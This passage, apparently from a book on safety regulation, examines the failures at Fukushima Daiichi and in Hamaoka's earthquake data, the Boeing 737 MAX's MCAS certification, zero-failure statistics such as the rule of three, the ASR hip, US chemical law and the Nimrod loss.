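5. Seawater also disabled the batteries of Units 1, 2 and 4, so operators lost most of their instruments and lighting. Unit 3's batteries ran for about 30 hours.

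One generator, at Unit 6, survived along with its switchgear, and operators used it to save Units 5 and 6. At the other units, restoring outside power would not have been enough, because the flood had ruined the equipment that distributed it.

More generators in the same basements would have added little protection because one flood could disable them all, just as one shared valve can disable several emergency pumps. The IAEA judged that the emergency power supply formally complied with its safety requirements, but nobody had adequately evaluated how a single cause could affect the whole supply.

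### Why the rules left out a long blackout

By the 1990s, regulators in several countries required reactors to cope without mains or generator power for a set time, typically the four to eight hours that batteries would last. But Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines for the regulator, told companies in its 1990 design guide that they need not consider a long blackout, because they could expect to repair the power lines or the generators quickly. Records released in 2012 showed that in the early 1990s the commission's staff had asked the utilities to help write the justification for this policy.

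The argument made sense for a broken cable or a faulty engine on an ordinary day, but it held only if whatever cut the lines left the generators repairable and the roads open. At Fukushima Daiichi, workers did not restore the first outside power line until 18 March. Japan had also failed to plan for losing the batteries as well, but this was less unusual, since most of the world's reactors were not designed to survive that.

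### Onagawa and Tokai

The Onagawa plant, owned by the Tohoku Electric Power Company, was 80 kilometers from the earthquake's epicenter, about half as far as Fukushima Daiichi. A tsunami of similar height struck it, and all three of its reactors shut down safely. The plant's original tsunami estimate, from 1970, was only two to three meters, no better than TEPCO's, but Tohoku built the plant 14.8 meters above the sea. Japanese accounts credit Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president of the company, who argued for high ground because of the 869 tsunami.

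Caution was easier to justify at Onagawa, where the jagged coastline magnifies waves and the region had records of very large ones. The plant was also lucky. The ground sank by about a meter during the earthquake, leaving the main site less than a meter above the highest water. Flooding disabled two generators, but one of the plant's five outside power lines survived.

The Tokai Daini plant, farther south, is better evidence of what modest measures could achieve. The civil engineers' method gave a wave of 4.9 meters there, but in 2007 the local prefecture published a scenario of 5.7 meters. The plant's owner accepted the higher figure and began raising a wall around its seawater pumps and sealing the pump pits. The 2011 tsunami reached 5.4 meters. It flooded the one pit that workers had not finished sealing and disabled one generator's pump, but the other two generators kept running. Acton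 and Hibbs believe that without this work the plant would almost certainly have lost all three generators. Tokai's owner faced a far smaller increase than TEPCO did, but it acted on a rival estimate without waiting for experts to agree.

### The regulator and the charge of capture

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It knew that TEPCO had raised its tsunami estimate in 2002 but never reviewed the calculation or changed the license. In 2006 it asked companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which mentioned tsunamis only in general terms. By the end of 2010 it had received reports on three of the Fukushima Daiichi reactors, but none covered tsunamis, and the tsunami checks were not due until 2016. In February 2011, after a review that concentrated on aging equipment, the agency allowed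 Unit 1 to run for another ten years.

The civil engineers' standard that TEPCO relied on was not independent either. A commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, reported in 2012 that the utilities had paid for the research behind it, and that more than half of the committee responsible for it came from utilities or organizations tied to them. The commission called the accident "manmade" and said the industry had captured its regulators. It said the utilities knew more than the officials who supervised them and used this advantage to delay or soften new rules.

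The blackout guideline is the clearest support for the charge of capture, because the regulated companies helped argue that a rule was unnecessary. The tsunami estimate is a more mixed case, since capture explains why nobody pressed TEPCO to hurry, but the mistaken estimate had wider support. The Central Disaster Management Council, which did not regulate nuclear plants, had rejected the same earthquake scenario. The IAEA notes that, according to Japanese reports, the regulator had no legal power to impose new requirements on an existing plant, so even a determined official could have done little more than persuade. Acton and Hibbs add that nuclear officials concentrated on earthquakes, seldom took advice from other fields and often believed that a severe accident was impossible.

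### Foreseeability in court

Japanese courts have mostly sided with the government and TEPCO's former executives. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable. The court reasoned that a seawall built to match the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the much larger tsunami of 2011.

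A month later the Tokyo District Court ruled very differently in a shareholders' lawsuit, ordering four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in June 2025. It held that the warnings had not been firm enough to oblige the executives to shut the plant down while they built defenses. In March 2025 the Supreme Court had also upheld the acquittal of two former vice presidents on criminal charges, finding that they could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size.

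Zhang (2026), in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, reports that in September 2026 the Osaka District Court rejected evacuees' claims against the state, reasoning that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident. The court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 plaintiffs, who had sought 2.9 billion. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for such damage even if it was not at fault, so such an award does not settle whether TEPCO could have foreseen the tsunami.

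The 2025 rulings are compatible with the National Research Council's criticism, because evidence can be strong enough to justify waterproof doors but too weak to justify closing a power plant or convicting someone. The argument that a seawall would have failed is also a weaker objection to protecting the generators and switchgear directly.

### Earthquake data at Hamaoka

After the accident, Japan created a more independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and gave it power to impose new standards on existing plants. Chubu Electric then applied to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. In 2012, Acton and Hibbs had written that Chubu strengthened Hamaoka beyond what the rules required. In September 2023, after nine years of review, the authority accepted Chubu's figure of 1,200 gal for the strongest expected shaking, according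 to Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026).

On 5 January 2026 Chubu admitted that it might have chosen its data to understate the danger. It had told the authority that it simulated 20 sets of earthquake waves and used the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that outside lawyers found employees had first picked the set they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average. The lawyers confirmed improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments and lacked the records to judge the other 17.

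Suppose simulations run without selection average 1,200 gal but vary widely, and an engineer wants to use one that gives 900. The engineer can run many more simulations, keep 19 that also average about 900, and present a set in which the chosen wave really is the most typical. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong, and only someone who sees the discarded simulations can detect the deception. These figures are invented, and Hamaoka's true value remains unknown.

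The manipulation began by 2012 at the latest, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026), and senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021. The investigators did not directly link the president or chairman to the manipulation. But ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026) reports that top management had harshly reprimanded the team handling the application over the delays. Both men resigned in September, and Chubu withdrew its applications, though it intends to apply again.

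In November the company announced penalties for seven former executives, according to Jiji Press's *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On 1 December Japanese media reported that the authority's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories, according to Zhang's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026). The new regulator examined the operator's estimate, which its predecessor had failed to do at Fukushima, but it began investigating the fraud only after a whistleblower's tip.

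## The Boeing 737 MAX: safety checks delegated to the manufacturer

Japan's regulator could check the arithmetic in Chubu's application but never saw the simulations the company had discarded. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depended even more directly on a manufacturer when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, because Boeing employees did part of the FAA's work. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

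Much of what is publicly known about the plane's certification comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so its judgments of Boeing and the FAA are those of one party. Its account of who knew what is based largely on Boeing's emails and test records.

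### What MCAS did

The angle of attack is the angle at which an airplane's wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the airplane stalls. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the airplane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down without any command from the pilots.

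The airplane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS would lower the nose of an airplane that was flying normally, and could lower it again after the pilots had corrected it. The software could have compared the two sensors and shut itself off when they disagreed, even though the comparison would not have revealed which one was wrong.

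The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic in Denpasar installed a refurbished sensor on the airplane that turned out to be faulty. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the crew struggled to keep it up. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told them to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stabilizer's movements and the use of the switches. The following morning, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. MCAS activated four times on the Ethiopian flight, although that airplane had no known technical problems beforehand.

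### The redesign of March 2016

Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the program, after finding that the MAX needed help to meet the FAA's requirements for behavior near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speeds. The force on a tail surface depends roughly on its angle multiplied by the square of the airspeed, so at half the speed the stabilizer has to move about four times as far for the same effect. But if MCAS moves it that far by mistake and the airplane then picks up speed in a dive, the force on the tail increases with the speed.

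Boeing did not repeat its analyses of what would happen if one or more parts failed, so they described a weaker system than the one it was going to install. De Havilland had made the opposite mistake with the Comet by testing a cabin section that was stronger than the cabins in service.

Within hours of approving the MCAS redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

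Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer and one of the managers who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him. The officials who took MCAS out of the manual did not understand what the software could do either.

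### Four seconds to react

Pilots were the main protection against an MCAS malfunction. Boeing expected them to recognize and counteract the stabilizer's unwanted movement, and FAA guidance assumed they would respond to such a condition within four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

The FAA does not accept designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. If Boeing had assumed that pilots would take ten seconds to react to an MCAS malfunction, the malfunction would have been classed as catastrophic, and MCAS could not have depended on one sensor. Boeing assumed four seconds, which put the malfunction in a milder class and made the single sensor acceptable. The hazard rating and much of the design therefore depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

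A calculation with invented figures shows how reliably pilots would have had to react for the assumption to be safe. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, the FAA's limit for a failure it classes as major. If only the pilots can then prevent a crash, at most one crew in 10,000 can fail to react in time without crashes exceeding the FAA's limit of one in a billion flight hours. Boeing would have needed about 30,000 simulator trials without a failure to demonstrate this rate with 95 percent confidence.

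Boeing repeated the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. It told the committee that it had found no record of sharing these documents with the FAA and that no rule required it to. The House staff accepted that there was no such rule but called Boeing's silence inexcusable.

A whistleblower later tried a similar experiment with three crews, according to an investigation by the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, directed by its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker.

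| Who had to react | Setting | Time to react | Time to complete the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, as FAA guidance assumed | Certification analysis | 4 seconds | |
| Boeing test pilot, 2012 | Simulator, unwanted MCAS activation | More than 10 seconds | |
| First crew | Simulator of an older 737 without MCAS | 7 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Second crew | Same | 9 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Third crew | Same | 11 seconds | 62 seconds |

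Three crews are a small sample, and the experiment had no formal controls. All three recovered, so a slow reaction was not always fatal, but MCAS was not pushing the nose down again during their recovery. The whistleblower told the committee that reactions took up to four times as long as assumed, although the slowest of these three crews took less than three times as long.

Real crews also had to work out which of several simultaneous warnings mattered, because a false angle-of-attack reading sets off alerts about airspeed and altitude, among others. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond without clear instructions to consider the combined effect of several alerts. In AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said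 the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed". In December 2018 Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had not run simulator tests before certification of how a combination of failures leading to unwanted MCAS activation would affect pilots.

### A new airplane on a 1967 design

Boeing applied for an amended type certificate for the MAX in January 2012, according to the Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department. An amended certificate extends the approval of an existing design to a changed version. The FAA had certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative.

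Derivative certification makes sense because parts that have flown for decades have a service record no test program can match, and examining them all again would take engineers away from what is new. But that record applies only while the systems around those parts stay the same. AECL had relied on old software after removing the interlocks that had made it safe in the Therac-20. Similarly, Boeing gave the MAX's stabilizer control system a new way to move the stabilizer without pilot input.

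The age of the design also affected the cockpit. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots prioritize them. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner line without one. The FAA granted the MAX an exception after Boeing argued that installing the system would be impractical and expensive. Such a display might have reduced the confusion on the two flights, though nobody can say whether it would have prevented the crashes.

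Airlines valued the MAX's resemblance to earlier 737s because their pilots could switch to it with little training. One of Boeing's design objectives was that these pilots would not need simulator training. Its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million with this customer alone.

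This objective influenced several engineering decisions. In 2013 Boeing managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might lead to simulator training. That June, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that pilots of the previous 737 needed no simulator session and estimated that the computer course would take about two hours.

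Making the MAX similar to its predecessor had a legitimate safety rationale, because a pilot who flies two versions of an airplane is less likely to confuse them if they work alike. But MCAS made the MAX behave differently when a sensor failed, and leaving it out of the manual and the training hid this difference from the pilots who were supposed to respond within four seconds.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

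Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, the FAA lets approved companies perform certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives check whether designs comply with FAA requirements. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them and they work alongside the people whose designs they review.

The House staff found four occasions in the MAX program when these representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. One representative endorsed the 2013 plan to play down the novelty of MCAS. At least four knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction, and the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another knew that Boeing was delivering airplanes with a cockpit alert that did not work.

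The 737 MAX had an alert that was supposed to tell pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software fault, the alert worked only on airplanes with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing reported the fault to its supplier in August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working. The FAA later said that the airplane did not need the alert to meet safety regulations, but that Boeing had to deliver it working because it was part of the approved design.

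Some representatives raised the right questions within Boeing. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative worried that MCAS could work against the pilot and about false sensor readings. Their colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted these concerns. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague doubted it but conceded that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might eventually end up with the stabilizer far out of position, which is close to what happened on both fatal flights.

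The representative did not take the 2016 concerns to the FAA. Not every failure to inform the FAA broke its rules, and someone who raises a problem with colleagues and receives a technical answer may sincerely believe it is settled. Fear may also have contributed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

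A later audit by the Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The auditors blamed gaps in communication, guidance that did not adequately cover new technology in existing models, and a delegation system that did not give Boeing's representatives enough independence. The House staff were more accusatory, writing of a "culture of concealment" and of regulatory capture, which a Japanese parliamentary commission had also alleged in nuclear power. But the two accounts agree on the main point, that the FAA approved the software without fully understanding it.

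### The case for delegation

The FAA had delegated safety checks to manufacturers' employees for decades before the MAX, and the inspector general's auditors acknowledged that the agency had historically maintained an excellent safety record. Boeing's engineers usually know its airplanes better than any official can, and the FAA would need far more specialists to make every finding itself. Officials who had to repeat routine checks could also have less time for unfamiliar hazards.

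The safety record shows that delegation is compatible with safe flying, but not how much delegation contributed, because better engines, training and air traffic control improved safety over the same decades. The record also comes mostly from familiar designs, so it provides little evidence of how the system handles a novel one.

Taking the delegated work back from Boeing would not have been enough by itself. FAA officials themselves approved MCAS's removal from the manual and the exception for the alerting system. The House staff also describe FAA managers overruling the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favor, including on lightning protection for Boeing's 787. In a draft 2020 survey of FAA safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49 percent believed it would not address safety concerns. An official with no Boeing connection would still have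 needed to know about the redesign and the simulator result. A duty to disclose such results would have addressed this problem more directly than replacing Boeing's representatives with government employees.

### Pilots and mechanics

Others have put more of the blame on the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. Photographs that supposedly documented the sensor's installation showed a different airplane, so investigators rejected them. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida company that had refurbished the sensor. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines staff opened the airplane's maintenance records the day after the crash, when they should have been sealed, though it is not known whether anyone altered them.

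The flight to Jakarta is the best evidence that a crew could survive the malfunction. If its captain had reported using the switches, the next crew might have known what to do. However, the crew that survived had a third pilot who could watch without flying. The manual also did not mention MCAS, so the captain could not explain what the stabilizer had done.

Three of the four pilots who died had long experience on 737s. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on the aircraft and the Lion Air first officer had more than 4,200, but the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. The Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator, but the FAA had not required simulator training.

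Mistakes by mechanics and pilots can help explain these two accidents, but they do not excuse the design. A safety assessment is meant to ensure that one failed sensor does not destroy an airplane flown by an ordinary crew. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed a disabled jet on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that designers should not set "inadvertent traps" for them.

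### The months between the crashes

In November 2018 Boeing and the FAA each warned pilots about false angle-of-attack readings. Neither warning named MCAS, and the FAA had deleted a reference to it from its draft. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that without a correction to MCAS, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

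This estimate looked worse over the fleet's lifetime than over a few months. If the fleet grew to 5,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, fifteen crashes would amount to one per 30 million flight hours, about 33 times the limit for catastrophic failures. At the same rate, 300 airplanes flying for another six months would have only a 1.5 percent chance of a crash. An official who expected a quick correction could therefore have thought the temporary risk tolerable.

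The October 2018 crash had already given officials a reason to think the estimate was too low. If the MAX fleet had accumulated about 200 airplane-years by then, which is plausible given its deliveries, the chance of at least one crash was about 2 percent at the estimated rate. One crash could have been bad luck, but by December officials also knew that Boeing had never reanalyzed the redesigned software. A draft FAA review in February 2019 found no violations of the regulations in Boeing's analyses.

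The FAA repeatedly justified its decision by saying it lacked the data to ground the airplane. As after the first Comet crash, the burden of proof was on those who wanted to stop flights. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the 15-crash estimate. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

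### The 2020 law and the later MAX models

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a larger spending law enacted on 27 December 2020. The Act added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating how pilots interact with an airplane, and it strengthened whistleblower protections, but it allowed delegation to continue. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Two are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on derivative designs to address new technology and exceptions.

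The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation concluded that, when the MAX was retested, Boeing improperly influenced at least one FAA simulator test of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Committee staff did not get all the documents and interviews they requested, so they could not determine how much such problems had affected the original certification.

In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX airplanes. These certificates are the last check on each airplane as it leaves the factory and are separate from approval of the design. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) returned part of this authority, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternating weeks. The agency found that production quality was comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority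 for all MAX and 787 airplanes from 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks allowed a fair comparison of routine factory inspections, and the FAA could have used this method much earlier. The result provides little evidence about delegated judgments on a new design, because every MAX with the dangerous version of MCAS could have passed a factory inspection.

The FAA (2026) approved the smaller MAX 7 on 3 August. The agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It required updated flight-control software, better cockpit alerts and a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet.

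The largest model, the MAX 10, followed on 20 October. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes it as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. It has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, and its approval set deadlines for the rest of the family. From October 2027, any newly certificated 737 must have protection against false angle-of-attack data and improved alerts. Airlines have until October 2029 to modify MAXs already in service, which must also let pilots silence stall and overspeed warnings.

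## Hip implants, chemicals and the Nimrod aircraft: no record of harm taken as proof of safety

Even after the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA at first said it lacked the data to ground the airplane. In the three cases below, regulators and owners went further and let a product stay in use because nobody had recorded the harm it could do. A longer record without harm is stronger evidence of safety, and statisticians have a simple rule for calculating how strong.

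### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has run n times without failing, and each run carries the same unknown chance of failure, p. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

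p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. They credited the formula to the statistician James Hanley and considered it accurate for n above 30.

| Record without a failure | Highest failure rate it cannot rule out |
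|---|---|
| 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's last | About 1 in 8 |
| 100 operations by one surgeon | About 1 in 33 |
| 3,000 patients in a drug trial | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million flight hours | About 1 in 333,000 |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 in a billion |

The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure and that future use will resemble past use. It gives no reassurance about a product that nobody has tested or monitored, because n is then zero and the failure rate could be anything.

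Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. Suppose a machine with ten essential parts has run 1,000 times without a failure. The rule gives each part a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent, and these limits add up to 3 percent for the machine. But applying the rule directly to the whole machine gives a limit of only 0.3 percent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule for compounding pessimism in this way. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using everything already known about the risk, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice when the prior knowledge is sound, but a false belief that a product is safe would enter the calculation in the same way.

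### Three billion hours

The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures in an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that rate. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate those hours. The target is not absurd, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

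They approached the problem differently, asking what someone with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without a failure. The rule of three gives a higher figure only because it uses 95 percent confidence, a stricter standard than an even chance.

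Manufacturers can also point to other evidence, such as a good development method. But if a method has produced ten good systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation still gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of being bad, far higher than one in a billion. Correcting errors also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent errors show up first. In one military control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that increasing testing nearly 12-fold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the errors each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running.

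Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the popular idea of having separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and the program runs once a second. Two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours if their failures are independent, but the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Independence is therefore essential, but proving it requires as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

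Neither paper rules out all measurement. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which receives only one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But flight-control software takes in data many times a second, and nobody can speed up its testing enough. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss ways to reduce risk.

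Littlewood and Strigini preferred to avoid needing such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 tests without a failure could support that figure, and separate protections had to provide the rest of the safety. Aviation authorities set no numerical limit for software errors and relied on good engineering practice. *Design for Validation* reports that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. The airliner's makers and regulators had good reasons for confidence, but test hours alone could not have proved that the software was as reliable as required.

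### Substantial equivalence and the ASR hip

Artificial hips don't need to be nearly that reliable, and a modest clinical trial could have revealed the danger of the ASR, a metal hip made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. American law did not require such a trial. Section 510(k) of the device law Congress passed in 1976 lets a manufacturer sell many devices after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. AECL had sold the Therac-25 this way. In 1996 the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 for a full approval, and that the review assessed equivalence rather than safety.

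The older device may have entered the market through a comparison with a still older one. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the ASR's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the earliest had gone out of use because they failed too often. Small changes can add up over such a chain. If each of 20 successive designs failed 5 percent more often than the one before, the last would fail about 2.7 times as often as the original design, though no single comparison would look alarming.

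The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a total hip replacement, in 2005 without a clinical trial. Its metal ball turned in a shallow metal cup, and wear could release cobalt and chromium particles that damaged the surrounding muscle and bone. DePuy, the manufacturer, blamed many of the early failures on surgeons setting the cup at a poor angle. The angle did matter, but a design that works only when surgeons place it almost perfectly will fail in ordinary hospitals.

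DePuy also made a resurfacing version, which capped the top of the patient's thighbone instead of replacing it. This version needed full approval in the United States, so the company had to submit clinical data. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the FDA had refused approval in August 2009, partly because of high concentrations of metal in patients' blood. The refusal was confidential, and the ASR XL, which used the same cup, stayed on the American market.

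DePuy recalled both versions in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide, some 37,000 of them in the United States. Data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had replaced about 12 percent of the resurfacing implants and 13 percent of the ASR XLs within five years. The British benchmark for a good hip was no more than 10 percent replaced within ten years. Registry data from 2011 showed that 29 percent of ASR XLs had been replaced after six years, and DePuy estimated internally that year that nearly 40 percent would fail within five. The later figures may partly reflect the recall, since worried patients had more tests and surgeons were more willing to operate, but the replacement rate had exceeded the benchmark before then.

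In 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal total hips. Congress had intended high-risk devices like these to go through full approval eventually, but the FDA took 40 years to require it.

### 62,000 chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act, also passed in 1976, left about 62,000 chemicals in use without requiring anyone to show that they were safe. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could restrict one only by showing that it presented an "unreasonable risk". To order a company to test a chemical, the agency generally needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, so tests were harder to require when little was known about a chemical.

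Companies had to notify the EPA of new chemicals but did not have to run safety tests first. They could start production if the agency did not act within 90 days, much as the 1938 drug law had approved medicines by default. In 2005 the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety test data. It also found that the EPA had required testing of fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

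One of the five was asbestos. Very strong evidence showed that its fibers cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA ordered a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The law required the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection, and the court held that the EPA had not properly considered measures short of a ban.

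The court also objected to the cost. The EPA estimated that the ban would save between 148 and 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, but the cost per life was far higher for some products. The judges remarked that toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over 13 years as the asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings the agency wanted to ban. Their argument about substitutes was stronger, because the EPA had not adequately examined whether asbestos-free brakes might cause more road deaths. If the agency could not ban asbestos, it had little hope of banning a chemical with weaker evidence against it. It did not use this power to ban another existing chemical for the next 25 years.

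Congress amended the law in June 2016 to remove the "least burdensome" requirement, make the EPA judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, and set deadlines for reviewing older chemicals. The agency must now decide whether each new chemical is safe before a company can sell it. For older chemicals, the EPA still has to show an unreasonable risk, just as NASA's managers had expected Thiokol's engineers to prove that launching Challenger was dangerous.

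In March 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States. Industry groups challenged the rule in court. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but dropped that plan the following month. The rule set a deadline of May 2026 for most asbestos sheet gaskets and gave some chlorine plants until 2036, 47 years after the first ban.

### The Nimrod's 30 years of flying

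The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft derived from the Comet, had a long record of use. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refueling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

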